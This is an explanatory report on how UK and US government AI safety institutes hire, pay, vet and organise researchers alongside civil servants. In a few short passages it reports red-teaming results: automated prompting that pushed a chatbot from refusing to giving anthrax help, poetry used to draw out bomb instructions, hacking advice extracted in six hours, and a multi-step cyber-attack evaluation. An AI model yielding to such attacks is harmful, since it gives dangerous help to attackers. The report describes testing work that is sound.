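# How government AI safety institutes combine machine learning researchers with civil servants

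## What government AI safety institutes are and who works in them

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose staff test advanced AI models and advise the government on the risks they find. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States soon had its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar organisations, including France and Japan. These bodies are unusual because machine learning researchers, some of whom left far better paid jobs at AI companies, work beside career civil servants. Most public information is about two institutes: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a testing body inside the US Commerce Department (the US centre), which has been renamed twice.

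The institutes' core work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A May 2026 New York Times article described an evaluation at UK AISI in which four specialists asked a chatbot for help making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before the public can use a model, and it requires the company to provide early access. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

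A career official is a permanent government employee who is expected to serve whichever government the voters elect. Ministers are the politicians who run departments and make decisions with advice from officials. Political appointees are people the government of the day chooses for posts and can remove. They fill many more senior posts in Washington than in London, and the US equivalents of ministers, such as the Commerce Secretary, are also appointees.

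### Why governments hired their own researchers

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, told the New York Times about a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. A minister can't check such claims from the people selling the technology unless someone on the government's side understands it as well as they do. Sunak said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, also argued that responsible action on something as new and fast-moving as advanced AI requires governments to develop their own technical expertise.

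That argument alone doesn't show that governments needed a new kind of body. They could have given the job to a regulator or paid universities to do it.

An AI safety institute tests models but, unlike a regulator, doesn't make or enforce rules. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, used the comparison of car safety, where a US federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and then prescribes standards for the industry. An AI safety institute does roughly the crash-testing part. Its staff can tell a company or a minister that a model's safeguards fail, but they can't order anyone to fix the model or keep it off the market.

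Universities have no such powers either. Academics do find serious flaws, and the New York Times mentions Italian researchers who used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model. But academics mostly work on models that are already public, while developers frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements behind this also allow testing in classified settings. The AI Security Institute's research agenda lists "state awareness" first among its routes to impact, which means keeping decision-makers in the UK government, the US government and national security partners informed about the state of frontier AI safety. Briefing ministers is part of the job for an institute's staff, whereas an academic may do it occasionally.

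Independent evaluation firms are now a third alternative, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting their work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also test themselves and hire outsiders. The best answer is probably that what government testers learn reaches people who can change the law. Government testers depend on the developer's cooperation, but so do outside firms, since a developer can limit what a firm sees or do without its evaluation altogether.

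### Who works there

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in a spring 2026 job advertisement, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, that it brings together researchers and engineers who would typically work at frontier AI companies with experienced civil servants and professionals from other sectors. The technical staff are the researchers and engineers, along with specialists in particular risks such as cyber attack. The institute says on its website that they come from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. Its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and large companies.

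Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard-educated American on the technical staff, leads the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. He chose the post over a technology job in San Francisco. The deputy director in the advertisement instead runs recruitment, personnel, finance, premises and security engineering, and must be comfortable "navigating Treasury processes" and talking to research engineers on the same day. Researchers cannot test anything until someone has had the software approved and secured the annual budget.

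### Names, dates and parent departments

The British organisation began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. (A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses.) Within months it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

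The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and in February 2025 changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement from that month, linked the change to the government's aims of safeguarding national security and protecting citizens from crime. The deputy director's advertisement still used the old name more than a year later.

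The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety".

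By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so it does not by itself indicate a change of mission. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The exact date of the renaming is unclear. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has its new title and was last modified on 30 September 2026. In late October, FedScoop called the centre "recently renamed" in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

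The US centre is still formally part of NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the summer of 2026, but current sources disagree about where it sits now. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* called DSIT "now scrapped", but on 1 December the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, in the footer beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

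UKTN is right and the footer is out of date. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as prime minister. The UK government redistributed the department's functions and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026. The government's page for the AI Security Institute had been updated by mid-November and places it in the Cabinet Office.

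The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release published two days after the fact sheet, gave the destination a slightly different name, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two names conflict less than they seem to, because the new office combines the prime minister's staff with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. It also contains a new AI Taskforce, which runs AI strategy and promotes the use of AI across the public sector. This taskforce is unrelated to the taskforces of 2023 apart from the name.

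In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) interprets the reshuffle as a sign that AI policy will be a high priority for the new government, but notes that some who have looked at the details worry about how it will work in practice. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister and leaves its testers in the same department as the officials whose job is to spread the technology.

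### Staff and money

Headcount figures published in the first half of 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) range from about 100 to about 250. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May. An advertisement for a deputy director, with a closing date in early April, gave around 250. A June advertisement for *Director AISI*, one of the institute's two leaders, gave approximately 200, of whom over 100 were technical.

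The lowest figure matches the number of technical staff, which the newspaper very likely mistook for the total. The gap between 200 and 250 is probably there because the institute counted different people in its two advertisements, for instance by including or leaving out contractors, people on loan from elsewhere, or unfilled posts. Neither advertisement defines "staff". The institute is unlikely to have shrunk in the spring, since its June advertisement mentions a "next phase of growth". It is safe to say that UK AISI had between 200 and 250 people in mid-2026, roughly half of them technical and the rest in policy, operations, delivery or national security work.

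UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The US centre gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press, in a story on WSOC-TV's site (2026), put at about one-eighth of the British budget. At the exchange rate that the New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million, so the ratio is a little closer to one-ninth, but one-eighth is a reasonable approximation. The New York Times also wrote that £360 million of government money backs the British institute. That can't be an annual sum and is presumably a total over several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at the current rate.

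In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The report doesn't give a period for the spending. The sum would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but would raise it by less than half if spread over four. UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which its budget line doesn't show.

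### No power to compel

Neither institute is a regulator, and developers give both of them access voluntarily. Both countries introduced enough new policy in 2026 that this description may be out of date.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November that UK AISI still has no legal power to make companies share models, and that changing this would take legislation. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported that Narayan, the AI minister, had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but he was talking about cyber defence. On 1 December, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked companies to be transparent rather than requiring it, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

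Testing is voluntary for developers in the US too, although more agencies are now involved. The US centre tests models under agreements negotiated with each developer. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency outside NIST, decides which models cross a secret threshold. The government then asks developers that have chosen to participate for up to 30 days of access to those models before their first release to selected partners. The White House completed the detailed framework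 in August without publishing it, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) also describes it as voluntary.

Because access is voluntary, the developer decides how much the testers see, and sources conflict on how much that is. UK AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Perhaps some companies share more than others, or share general methods and withhold the specifics.

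The arrangement also depends on governments other than the institute's own. Most frontier developers are American, and in September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. It is the better funded of the two institutes, with 100-odd technical staff and a direct line to the prime minister, but it had no legal means of forcing the developers to restore access.

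## Hiring and paying researchers under public service rules

UK AISI competes for researchers with companies that normally take about a week from application to first day. Government departments usually can't hire that fast. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires them to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, so they have to advertise jobs and assess applicants against published criteria. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, checks that they comply. The institute has obtained exemptions from the usual rules on competition, nationality and pay.

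### Open competition and the exceptions to it

A researcher who enters an open competition at the AI Security Institute sends a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills tests and has two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leaders. The tests can be technical interviews or take-home coding exercises, according to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Someone applying to lead a workstream, a research team with one subject and one lead, also has to give a 30- to 45-minute presentation on their strategy for it.

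Many of the technical staff didn't join through an open competition. The 2010 Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment when the needs of the civil service justify it, and the Commission currently recognises ten kinds of exception. UK AISI uses the exception for temporary appointments. According to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2025), a department needs the Commission's advance approval to use this exception if the job lasts more than two years or pays at least the minimum for a director, a senior grade known as Pay Band 2.

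The salary limit is awkward for an institute that pays engineers well. UK AISI advertised its Director's post from £100,000, so an engineer on £105,000 exceeds the limit even if they manage nobody. In 2024 the institute raised the problem with the Civil Service Commission, and together they piloted "class approvals", which are described in the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission approves a small number of appointments of a certain type before the institute has picked the candidates. In return, the institute must give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it hired.

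Appointments of the best-paid recruits are public. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute appointed this way between April and October 2025. All 15, including research engineers, software engineers, a head of testing and a chief information security officer, got 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 people on the list joined other programmes on secondment, so they stayed employed by their home organisations.

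That list leaves out anyone paid below director level, so the full number is higher. In its *Response* to a freedom of information request in 2024, DSIT wrote that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff at the institute, with skills "not currently available to the Civil Service".

In 2024–25 the Commission received 126 requests to appoint someone by exception at director-level grade or pay. It approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and refused none. Departments may be dropping weak cases before they submit them, since the Commission encourages them to discuss plans early. Still, the need for approval seems to shape how the institute hires more than it prevents hires. The Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, said that the work with the institute hadn't lowered standards, although her own staff helped design the scheme.

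The Commission was a little more critical in its audits. It rated DSIT, which was then the institute's parent department, as "fair", along with 19 of the other 38 organisations it audited in full. Common serious breaches across government included failing to get approval for exceptions above the salary limit. A separate review of exceptions that departments approved themselves in summer 2024 found that the departments had occasionally failed to justify an appointment or its length. These findings cover whole departments, so they don't reveal much about UK AISI in particular.

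A temporary recruit can stay beyond two years by winning an open competition, or the institute can ask the Commission to approve an extension. The institute can also make the recruit permanent through a merit-based process that the Commission has approved.

### Nationality

UK civil service jobs are mostly open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and to EU citizens with settled status. That rules out most American and Chinese researchers, who make up a large part of the field.

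The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical recruits have to meet the normal rules. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is American, for example. The two leadership posts advertised in June 2026 followed the same division. Under the *Chief Research Officer* advertisement, applicants who didn't meet the nationality rules could ask for "an alternative appointment route", subject to approval and any visa requirements. The advertisement for Director, who leads on policy, national security and operations, listed only the standard nationalities.

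The institute doesn't explain the alternative route, which may be based on the Aliens' Employment Act 1955. That act lets ministers certify that a foreign national has exceptional qualifications for a civil post.

The exemption doesn't apply to every technical job. In its August 2026 *Workstream Lead* advertisement, the AI Security Institute gave the standard nationality list and said it couldn't sponsor visas through that campaign. A month earlier, it had encouraged people of any nationality to apply for a less senior engineering post. Security clearance is a separate requirement, and usually depends on some years of UK residence.

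### Salary bands and the technical allowance

The civil service pays people by grade, with a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff because ordinary grades don't pay enough to attract them. UK AISI's technical roles are outside that framework too. The institute says this is because the work needs in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures.

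That reason is convincing for someone who leads research on chemical weapons risks, but less so for some other jobs. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute used the same sentence in its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement for a software engineer to make its computer systems secure. Applicants didn't need to be security specialists, and a practical understanding of AI risks was only desirable. The job didn't call for rare expertise in AI architectures, though the institute probably has to pay more than other departments to hire a good software engineer.

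Each technical salary has two parts, a base salary and a technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, but the institute's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The July advertisement gave these bands, and the last column follows from the contribution rate:

| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
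|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

The allowance makes up roughly 40% to 50% of a researcher's salary. It lets the institute pay far more in cash without moving anyone to a higher grade, and it limits pension costs. Someone at Level 7 gets about half the pension contribution of an official whose £145,000 salary is fully pensionable.

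The split between base salary and allowance varies. In an April 2026 advertisement for a research scientist, AISI offered the same totals for Levels 4 to 6 as in July, but with a lower base and a larger allowance. A pay rise or a difference between London and national rates could explain the change. Total pay would be the same with the July split, but the pension contribution would be £1,400 to £1,700 a year higher.

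The totals haven't changed much since the institute opened. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in November 2023 that the first advertisements offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. Levels 4 to 6 still cover exactly that range, so inflation has reduced what those salaries are worth while competition for AI researchers has grown.

### How this compares with company pay

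Good figures for what frontier developers pay in London are hard to find, partly because the companies often leave salaries out of job ads. The Stack noted that recent OpenAI and DeepMind vacancies didn't disclose pay, so it cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million.

That figure is eight years old and covered only a few star researchers, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary offer today, but it gives a sense of scale. UK AISI's highest standard salary, £145,000, is about $193,000 at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May 2026. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI paid its stars before ChatGPT existed. Pay at the top of the field has very likely risen since, though the gap for a junior engineer is probably much smaller.

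For most officials, the civil service pension makes up some of the pay gap with the private sector. The Institute for Government's *Pay reform for the senior civil service* (2021) estimated that the pension in effect removes about half of the gap. It does much less for the AI safety institute's researchers, because their pension contributions are based on only part of their salary and the gap they face is larger to begin with. A researcher in their twenties on a two-year appointment also may not care much about a pension.

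### Two equal leaders on unequal pay

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer, whom it described as "equal co-leaders" with joint responsibility for strategy, delivery and reputation. It offered the Director £100,000 to £162,500 and the Chief Research Officer £230,000 to £240,000, a difference of at least £67,500.

At the minimum salaries, employer pension contributions bring the Director's package to £128,970 and the Chief Research Officer's to £296,631, 2.3 times as much. At the top of both ranges, the ratio falls to about 1.5. These figures assume that each full salary is pensionable, as the advertised contributions imply. If part of the Chief Research Officer's salary were a technical allowance, the actual contribution would be smaller.

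The pay gap between the two roles mostly reflects what candidates could earn elsewhere. The institute wanted a Chief Research Officer with a significant body of original research in frontier AI, and people with that record can usually work for a frontier developer. The Director needed a strong understanding of AI, or the ability to acquire one quickly, plus experience of running a complex organisation and advising ministers. Quite a few senior officials meet that description, and many already work for similar pay.

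The Director's post pays less than the market rate. The Institute for Government found in 2021 that civil service directors earned half as much as their private sector equivalents and two thirds as much as those elsewhere in the public sector. The government could keep to its usual pay scale for the Director because enough capable people accept it, but it presumably didn't believe this was true for the Chief Research Officer.

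The difference in pay could cause trouble between the two leaders. They have to settle disagreements as equals, but their salaries are public, so their staff know which of them earns more. An official might reasonably resent this, since the Director answers for security, the budget and advice to ministers. But a researcher who gave up a much larger salary to take the job might feel they had made the bigger sacrifice. There is no public evidence that pay has harmed the leaders' relationship, and its effect probably depends largely on the people involved.

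The same inversion occurs at lower levels. In spring 2026 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) offered £81,000 to £117,800 for the deputy director who runs its operations. A workstream lead starts at £125,000, although the deputy director sits on the executive committee and has much wider responsibilities. In July, AISI offered £44,620 for an official to work on its pay and retention problems. That is close to the base salary of a Level 4 researcher, who gets at least £37,645 on top of it.

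The Chief Research Officer would also earn more than the director general in charge of the wider group to which the institute belonged. In February 2026, Dunton reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that the department wanted a director general with technical curiosity who could empower experts, and that it said it wasn't looking for the most technical person in the room.

It isn't clear whether the higher salary was enough to fill the post. In August, UKTN reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and start-up founder, had become Director and that Nate Burnikell, a long-serving official, had become chief strategy officer. In October, the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. In November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister as the institute's two "Directors".

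### The rules in the United States

The US centre has less room to raise pay. Most federal civil servants are on a national scale called the General Schedule, and federal law caps their salaries, including the supplement for expensive cities, at $197,200 in 2026. That is about £148,000 at the New York Times' exchange rate, almost the same as the top standard salary for a UK AISI researcher. The British institute's offer to a Chief Research Officer, £230,000, is about $307,000, more than one and a half times the US cap.

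NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has had its own pay system since 1988. It replaced the General Schedule's 15 grades with a few broad bands for each type of career, so managers have more freedom to set starting salaries and can reward good performance without making scientists wait years for step increases. But pay is still capped, so NIST can't match a serious offer from a frontier developer.

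Direct hiring speeds up recruitment without changing the salary. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's central personnel agency, can allow it when suitable candidates are scarce or the need is critical. An agency still announces the job but can then choose a qualified person without ranking all the applicants or giving veterans the usual preference. Federal agencies can normally appoint only US citizens to permanent civil service jobs, so direct hiring doesn't open these jobs to foreign researchers the way UK AISI's exemption does.

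The US centre can get around the cap by borrowing people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university can lend a researcher to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The researcher stays on the university's payroll at the same salary, and the agency can reimburse the university. State governments and many nonprofits can lend staff too, but private companies can't, so an engineer at OpenAI would have to resign and accept a federal salary to join the centre.

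### Arguments for and against exceptional pay

The argument for paying researchers more is that hardly any suitable candidates would join otherwise. DSIT told the Commission that the institute needed AI skills it couldn't find anywhere in government. Jarnecki and Buckley (2025) argued in *Recruiting and Retaining Civil Service Technologists* that the civil service has trouble recruiting even ordinary technical staff. They called for better pay and other incentives for specialists in fields such as cyber security and data science, partly because governments otherwise hire expensive consultants.

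The institute's record partly supports this. It had to pay well above the normal civil service scale, but it has recruited more than 100 technical staff on salaries far below what the best-paid researchers earn at companies. Quinn, a journalist at the technology site DIGIT, quoted a report that reached a similar view about government technologists in general. The report described matching private salaries as unrealistic for the government, but called for a "realistic offer on pay". It also suggested letting technologists give up some of their employer's pension contributions for a higher salary. UK AISI's allowance has a similar effect, except that the researchers don't get to choose.

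The extra pay is small relative to the institute's £66 million budget. If 100 technical staff received allowances averaging £50,000, the total would be £5 million a year, less than a tenth of the budget. The difference between the two leaders' minimum packages is about £168,000, or 0.25% of the budget. That difference is worth paying if a good research leader stops the institute from spending a year on the wrong tests.

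Fairness and precedent are harder to deal with. The two leaders are supposed to carry equal responsibility, and only the outside job market justifies paying one of them so much more. Officials in other parts of government can make the same argument. In March 2026, City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000* reported that the Ministry of Defence wanted a chief AI officer to run a technology centre and bring AI into military operations. Whoever takes that job could point to the Chief Research Officer's £230,000 and ask for a raise. The Commission has already extended class approvals to other organisations, so the institute's hiring methods have spread. Its pay could spread too, which would be far more expensive for a government that employs thousands of technologists.

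I think the case for exceptional pay is strong for jobs that require frontier AI research experience, and weaker the closer a job is to ordinary software or security engineering. The institute could defend its salaries better if it explained the exemption separately for each role.

Pay alone may not solve the problem. The Institute for Government warned that reforming senior pay would do little by itself to stop officials from changing jobs so often, and that changing the incentives for promotion would help more. UK AISI hasn't settled its approach. In its July advertisement, it described pay and retention as top priorities for its leaders and wanted the new recruit to make senior pay and technical allowances clearer.

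### What attracts recruits besides money

Recruits who have spoken publicly tend to mention influence and colleagues. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, said on its careers page that he found it "extremely motivating" to do technical work alongside policy experts and civil servants. Yarin Gal, a former research director, said the institute was at the centre of the action, where it could have real impact. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, Davies said companies "actually strengthen their system with us" by taking his team's findings, trying to fix the flaws and reporting back.

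The institute also advertises early access to models from several companies, plenty of computing power and work with national security experts. The early access to models is an advantage over an academic post. Researchers at a frontier developer can see more of their own company's models than UK AISI can, but they seldom get to test a competitor's unreleased model.

It also promises freedom from "product pressure," opportunities to publish, and early responsibility for important problems. Early responsibility may matter a lot to younger people. Davies was leading the red team at 25, and few companies would have given him a comparable role in government policy.

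These accounts come mostly from recruitment material and from people who accepted the job. Researchers who turned the institute down might list different priorities, probably with salary closer to the top. The institute's concern about retention suggests that a sense of purpose helps attract researchers, but that they still care about pay.

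## Security clearance and work with intelligence agencies

New researchers at UK AISI can't start until their background checks are complete. The checks also affect how much of the institute's work they can see, because some of what the government knows about hostile states, terrorists and criminals is secret. The institute needs that knowledge to test for the right dangers, but many of the people best able to build the tests are foreign or have only recently moved to Britain.

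### The UK vetting levels

The department responsible for a post decides which level of vetting it requires. Everyone in government starts with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The employer confirms the recruit's identity, right to work in the UK and employment history, and looks for "unspent" convictions, which the person still has to disclose. BPSS isn't formally a clearance, but according to the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, it gives access to OFFICIAL material, which is most of what civil servants handle. Staff with only BPSS can see SECRET material in exceptional cases, under supervision.

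The counter-terrorist check (CTC) adds a security questionnaire, a search for spent convictions and a search of the records of the Security Service (MI5). It is for people who will work near public figures or in buildings that terrorists might attack, or who will see information useful to terrorists. It doesn't give access to SECRET files. UK AISI works from a government building on Parliament Square, which may be one reason why it strongly prefers recruits who are eligible for this check.

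The security check (SC) also covers the person's credit and financial history. Someone who passes can regularly use SECRET material without supervision and occasionally use TOP SECRET material under supervision.

Developed vetting (DV) is for people who need regular access to TOP SECRET material. Investigators review the applicant's finances in full, including those shared with a partner, and speak to referees. They also interview the applicant, usually for about three hours. *United Kingdom Security Vetting* lists family, past drug use, money, foreign travel, hobbies and general political views among the interview topics. The interviewer wants to know whether anyone could bribe or blackmail the applicant.

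| Level | Main access | Usual UK residence | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | OFFICIAL material | No fixed period | About 5–10 days |
| CTC | Sites, people and information at risk from terrorism | 3 years | Target of 25 days |
| SC | SECRET material | 5 years | Target of 25 days |
| DV | TOP SECRET material | 10 years | Target of 95 days |

The five-year figure for SC comes from the AI Security Institute's July 2026 advertisement for a security engineer. The figures for CTC and DV are what government departments usually expect, though they can sometimes accept less. The BPSS time is a rough estimate from *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?*, published by the job board Security Cleared Jobs.

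In January 2023, UK Security Vetting, the government's main vetting provider, was falling far short of its targets for the other levels. It aimed to finish 85% of cases on time. *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that it finished only 15% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days in September 2022. Its DV performance was lowest in April 2022, when it finished 7% of cases within 95 days.

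UK Security Vetting has apparently recovered. In the Cabinet Office's *Defence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament from April, the minister Dan Jarvis said that the service continued to meet its agreed targets for every type of clearance. He wouldn't release detailed performance data, so outsiders can't check how long a typical researcher waits.

Even a 25-day wait is much longer than the week or so an AI company needs to hire someone. Candidates can't apply for clearance in advance, because a sponsor, usually the employer, must confirm that the job requires it. UK Security Vetting advises them not to leave their current job until the clearance comes through. A DV case that meets the target still takes more than three months, which is a lot of time to lose from a two-year appointment if the recruit can't do other work in the meantime.

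### US clearances

The US has three levels of clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence material requires further approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Getting cleared takes longer than the British targets. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a federal progress report, states that the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 92 days for Secret and 205 days for Top Secret.

Officials have since switched to reporting an average over all cases, which ClearanceJobs, a trade site, put at 243 days for Top Secret clearances. Investigators take 97 of those days to gather the information, and adjudicators take 126 to evaluate it. The older figure left out the slowest tenth of cases, so the newer one doesn't show that the process has slowed.

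In the United States, only citizens can hold a full clearance. A 1995 executive order allows an agency with a compelling reason to give a foreign expert limited access for a specific project, but only to information that the US could release to that person's country. The British system is more open to foreigners. They can often qualify after enough years in the country, although the government reserves some posts for UK nationals and marks some documents for British eyes only.

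The citizenship rule probably hurts the US centre less than it would hurt UK AISI, because federal hiring rules already keep most foreign researchers out.

### What UK AISI asks of its own staff

Recruits to UK AISI need only BPSS unless the job advertisement names a higher level. The security engineer's post in July was an exception. The engineer would help to build the systems that control who can log in and what they can read, and the vetting guidance extends SC to people who could do as much damage as someone with regular access to SECRET files. An engineer who looks after a server may therefore need more vetting than a researcher who designs the chemistry questions stored on it.

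The two leadership posts advertised in June 2026 had different vetting requirements. The Director had to obtain SC clearance before appointment and would lead the institute's dealings with the national security community. The AI Security Institute listed baseline checks and "UK security vetting requirements relevant to the role" for the Chief Research Officer, and warned that the route for other nationalities could delay the start date.

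This looks like a deliberate compromise. A firm SC requirement would have ruled out most candidates from San Francisco, since few have lived in Britain for five years. The government could accept some uncertainty about the Chief Research Officer's clearance because the Director would handle the most sensitive relationships. But under the advertised terms, the Chief Research Officer would also be one of the government's main sources of scientific judgement on frontier AI and would have to advise the national security community. Without clearance, they could explain to intelligence officials what a model can do, but couldn't read the officials' evidence about who is trying to use it.

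Security Check (SC) clearance is not especially high for the Director either. It allows only occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material, so a Director who needed more would also have to go through Developed Vetting (DV).

Xander Davies, an American, leads the red team, which shows how much a foreign researcher can do. The institute hasn't published his clearance level. He is 25 and came from Harvard, so he has probably lived in Britain for less than the five years that SC normally requires. His team's main work doesn't obviously depend on secrets, since its findings go to the companies, whose engineers mostly have no reason to hold a UK clearance. The team recently took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express.

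### Dividing the work between cleared and uncleared staff

UK AISI hasn't published how it separates secret work from the rest, but the vetting rules suggest one way. The institute's cyber tests include a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Engineers without clearance can build such a test from published research and well-known hacking techniques. They can also connect the model to the network, run trial attacks and fix whatever breaks.

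A colleague with security clearance then adds intelligence that the engineers can't see. Suppose intelligence reports show that a hostile group can already complete the first 20 steps but usually fails at step 21. A model that helps with step 21 is then far more dangerous than one that speeds up the first 20, even if both models complete the same number of steps. The colleague could give step 21 more weight, or run a version of the test with real details in a secure facility and send the results only to people with clearance.

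The best-documented similar examples are American. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from other parts of government may join the US centre's tests, which can take place in classified settings. The centre has also worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, on a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale released in October. They cover ordinary-looking requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models. Test writers may therefore have to keep their questions confidential even if they used nothing from intelligence agencies.

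Another approach is to let two parties run a test without showing each other everything. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work well enough, an agency could test a company's model with secret questions without revealing them to the company. But this wouldn't help an uncleared researcher understand the answers.

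The main drawback of dividing the work is that the people who built a test don't learn how others use it. Suppose a model completes the network attack in three attempts out of ten, but two of those successes came from a bug in the simulation. The engineer who built it might spot the problem at once. But if the figure is in a classified report, the engineer won't know that anyone is relying on it and can't warn the report's readers.

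Colleagues with clearance can tell uncleared researchers what to test without explaining why, for example by asking for a test on older industrial equipment. This helps with the next test, but the researcher has to take the request on trust. If the intelligence rests on a mistaken idea of what AI models can do, the people most likely to notice the mistake never see the intelligence. This may also make the job less rewarding for researchers who joined to have influence. An institute can reduce these problems by putting at least one person with both clearance and strong technical skills on each sensitive team, though such people are scarce.

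### Working links in Britain

UK AISI's closest ties are with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ and advises the country on cyber defence. Some of the institute's staff, including Adam Beaumont, come from the intelligence agencies. Beaumont was GCHQ's chief AI officer before he became the institute's interim director in October 2025. The institute works with the agencies to identify new threats, and it shares some of its research only with certain government bodies and companies.

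The government set out several other partnerships when it renamed the institute in February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing and domestic security. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. An AI researcher can't easily study this alone, because making or possessing such images is a crime even when done to test a model.

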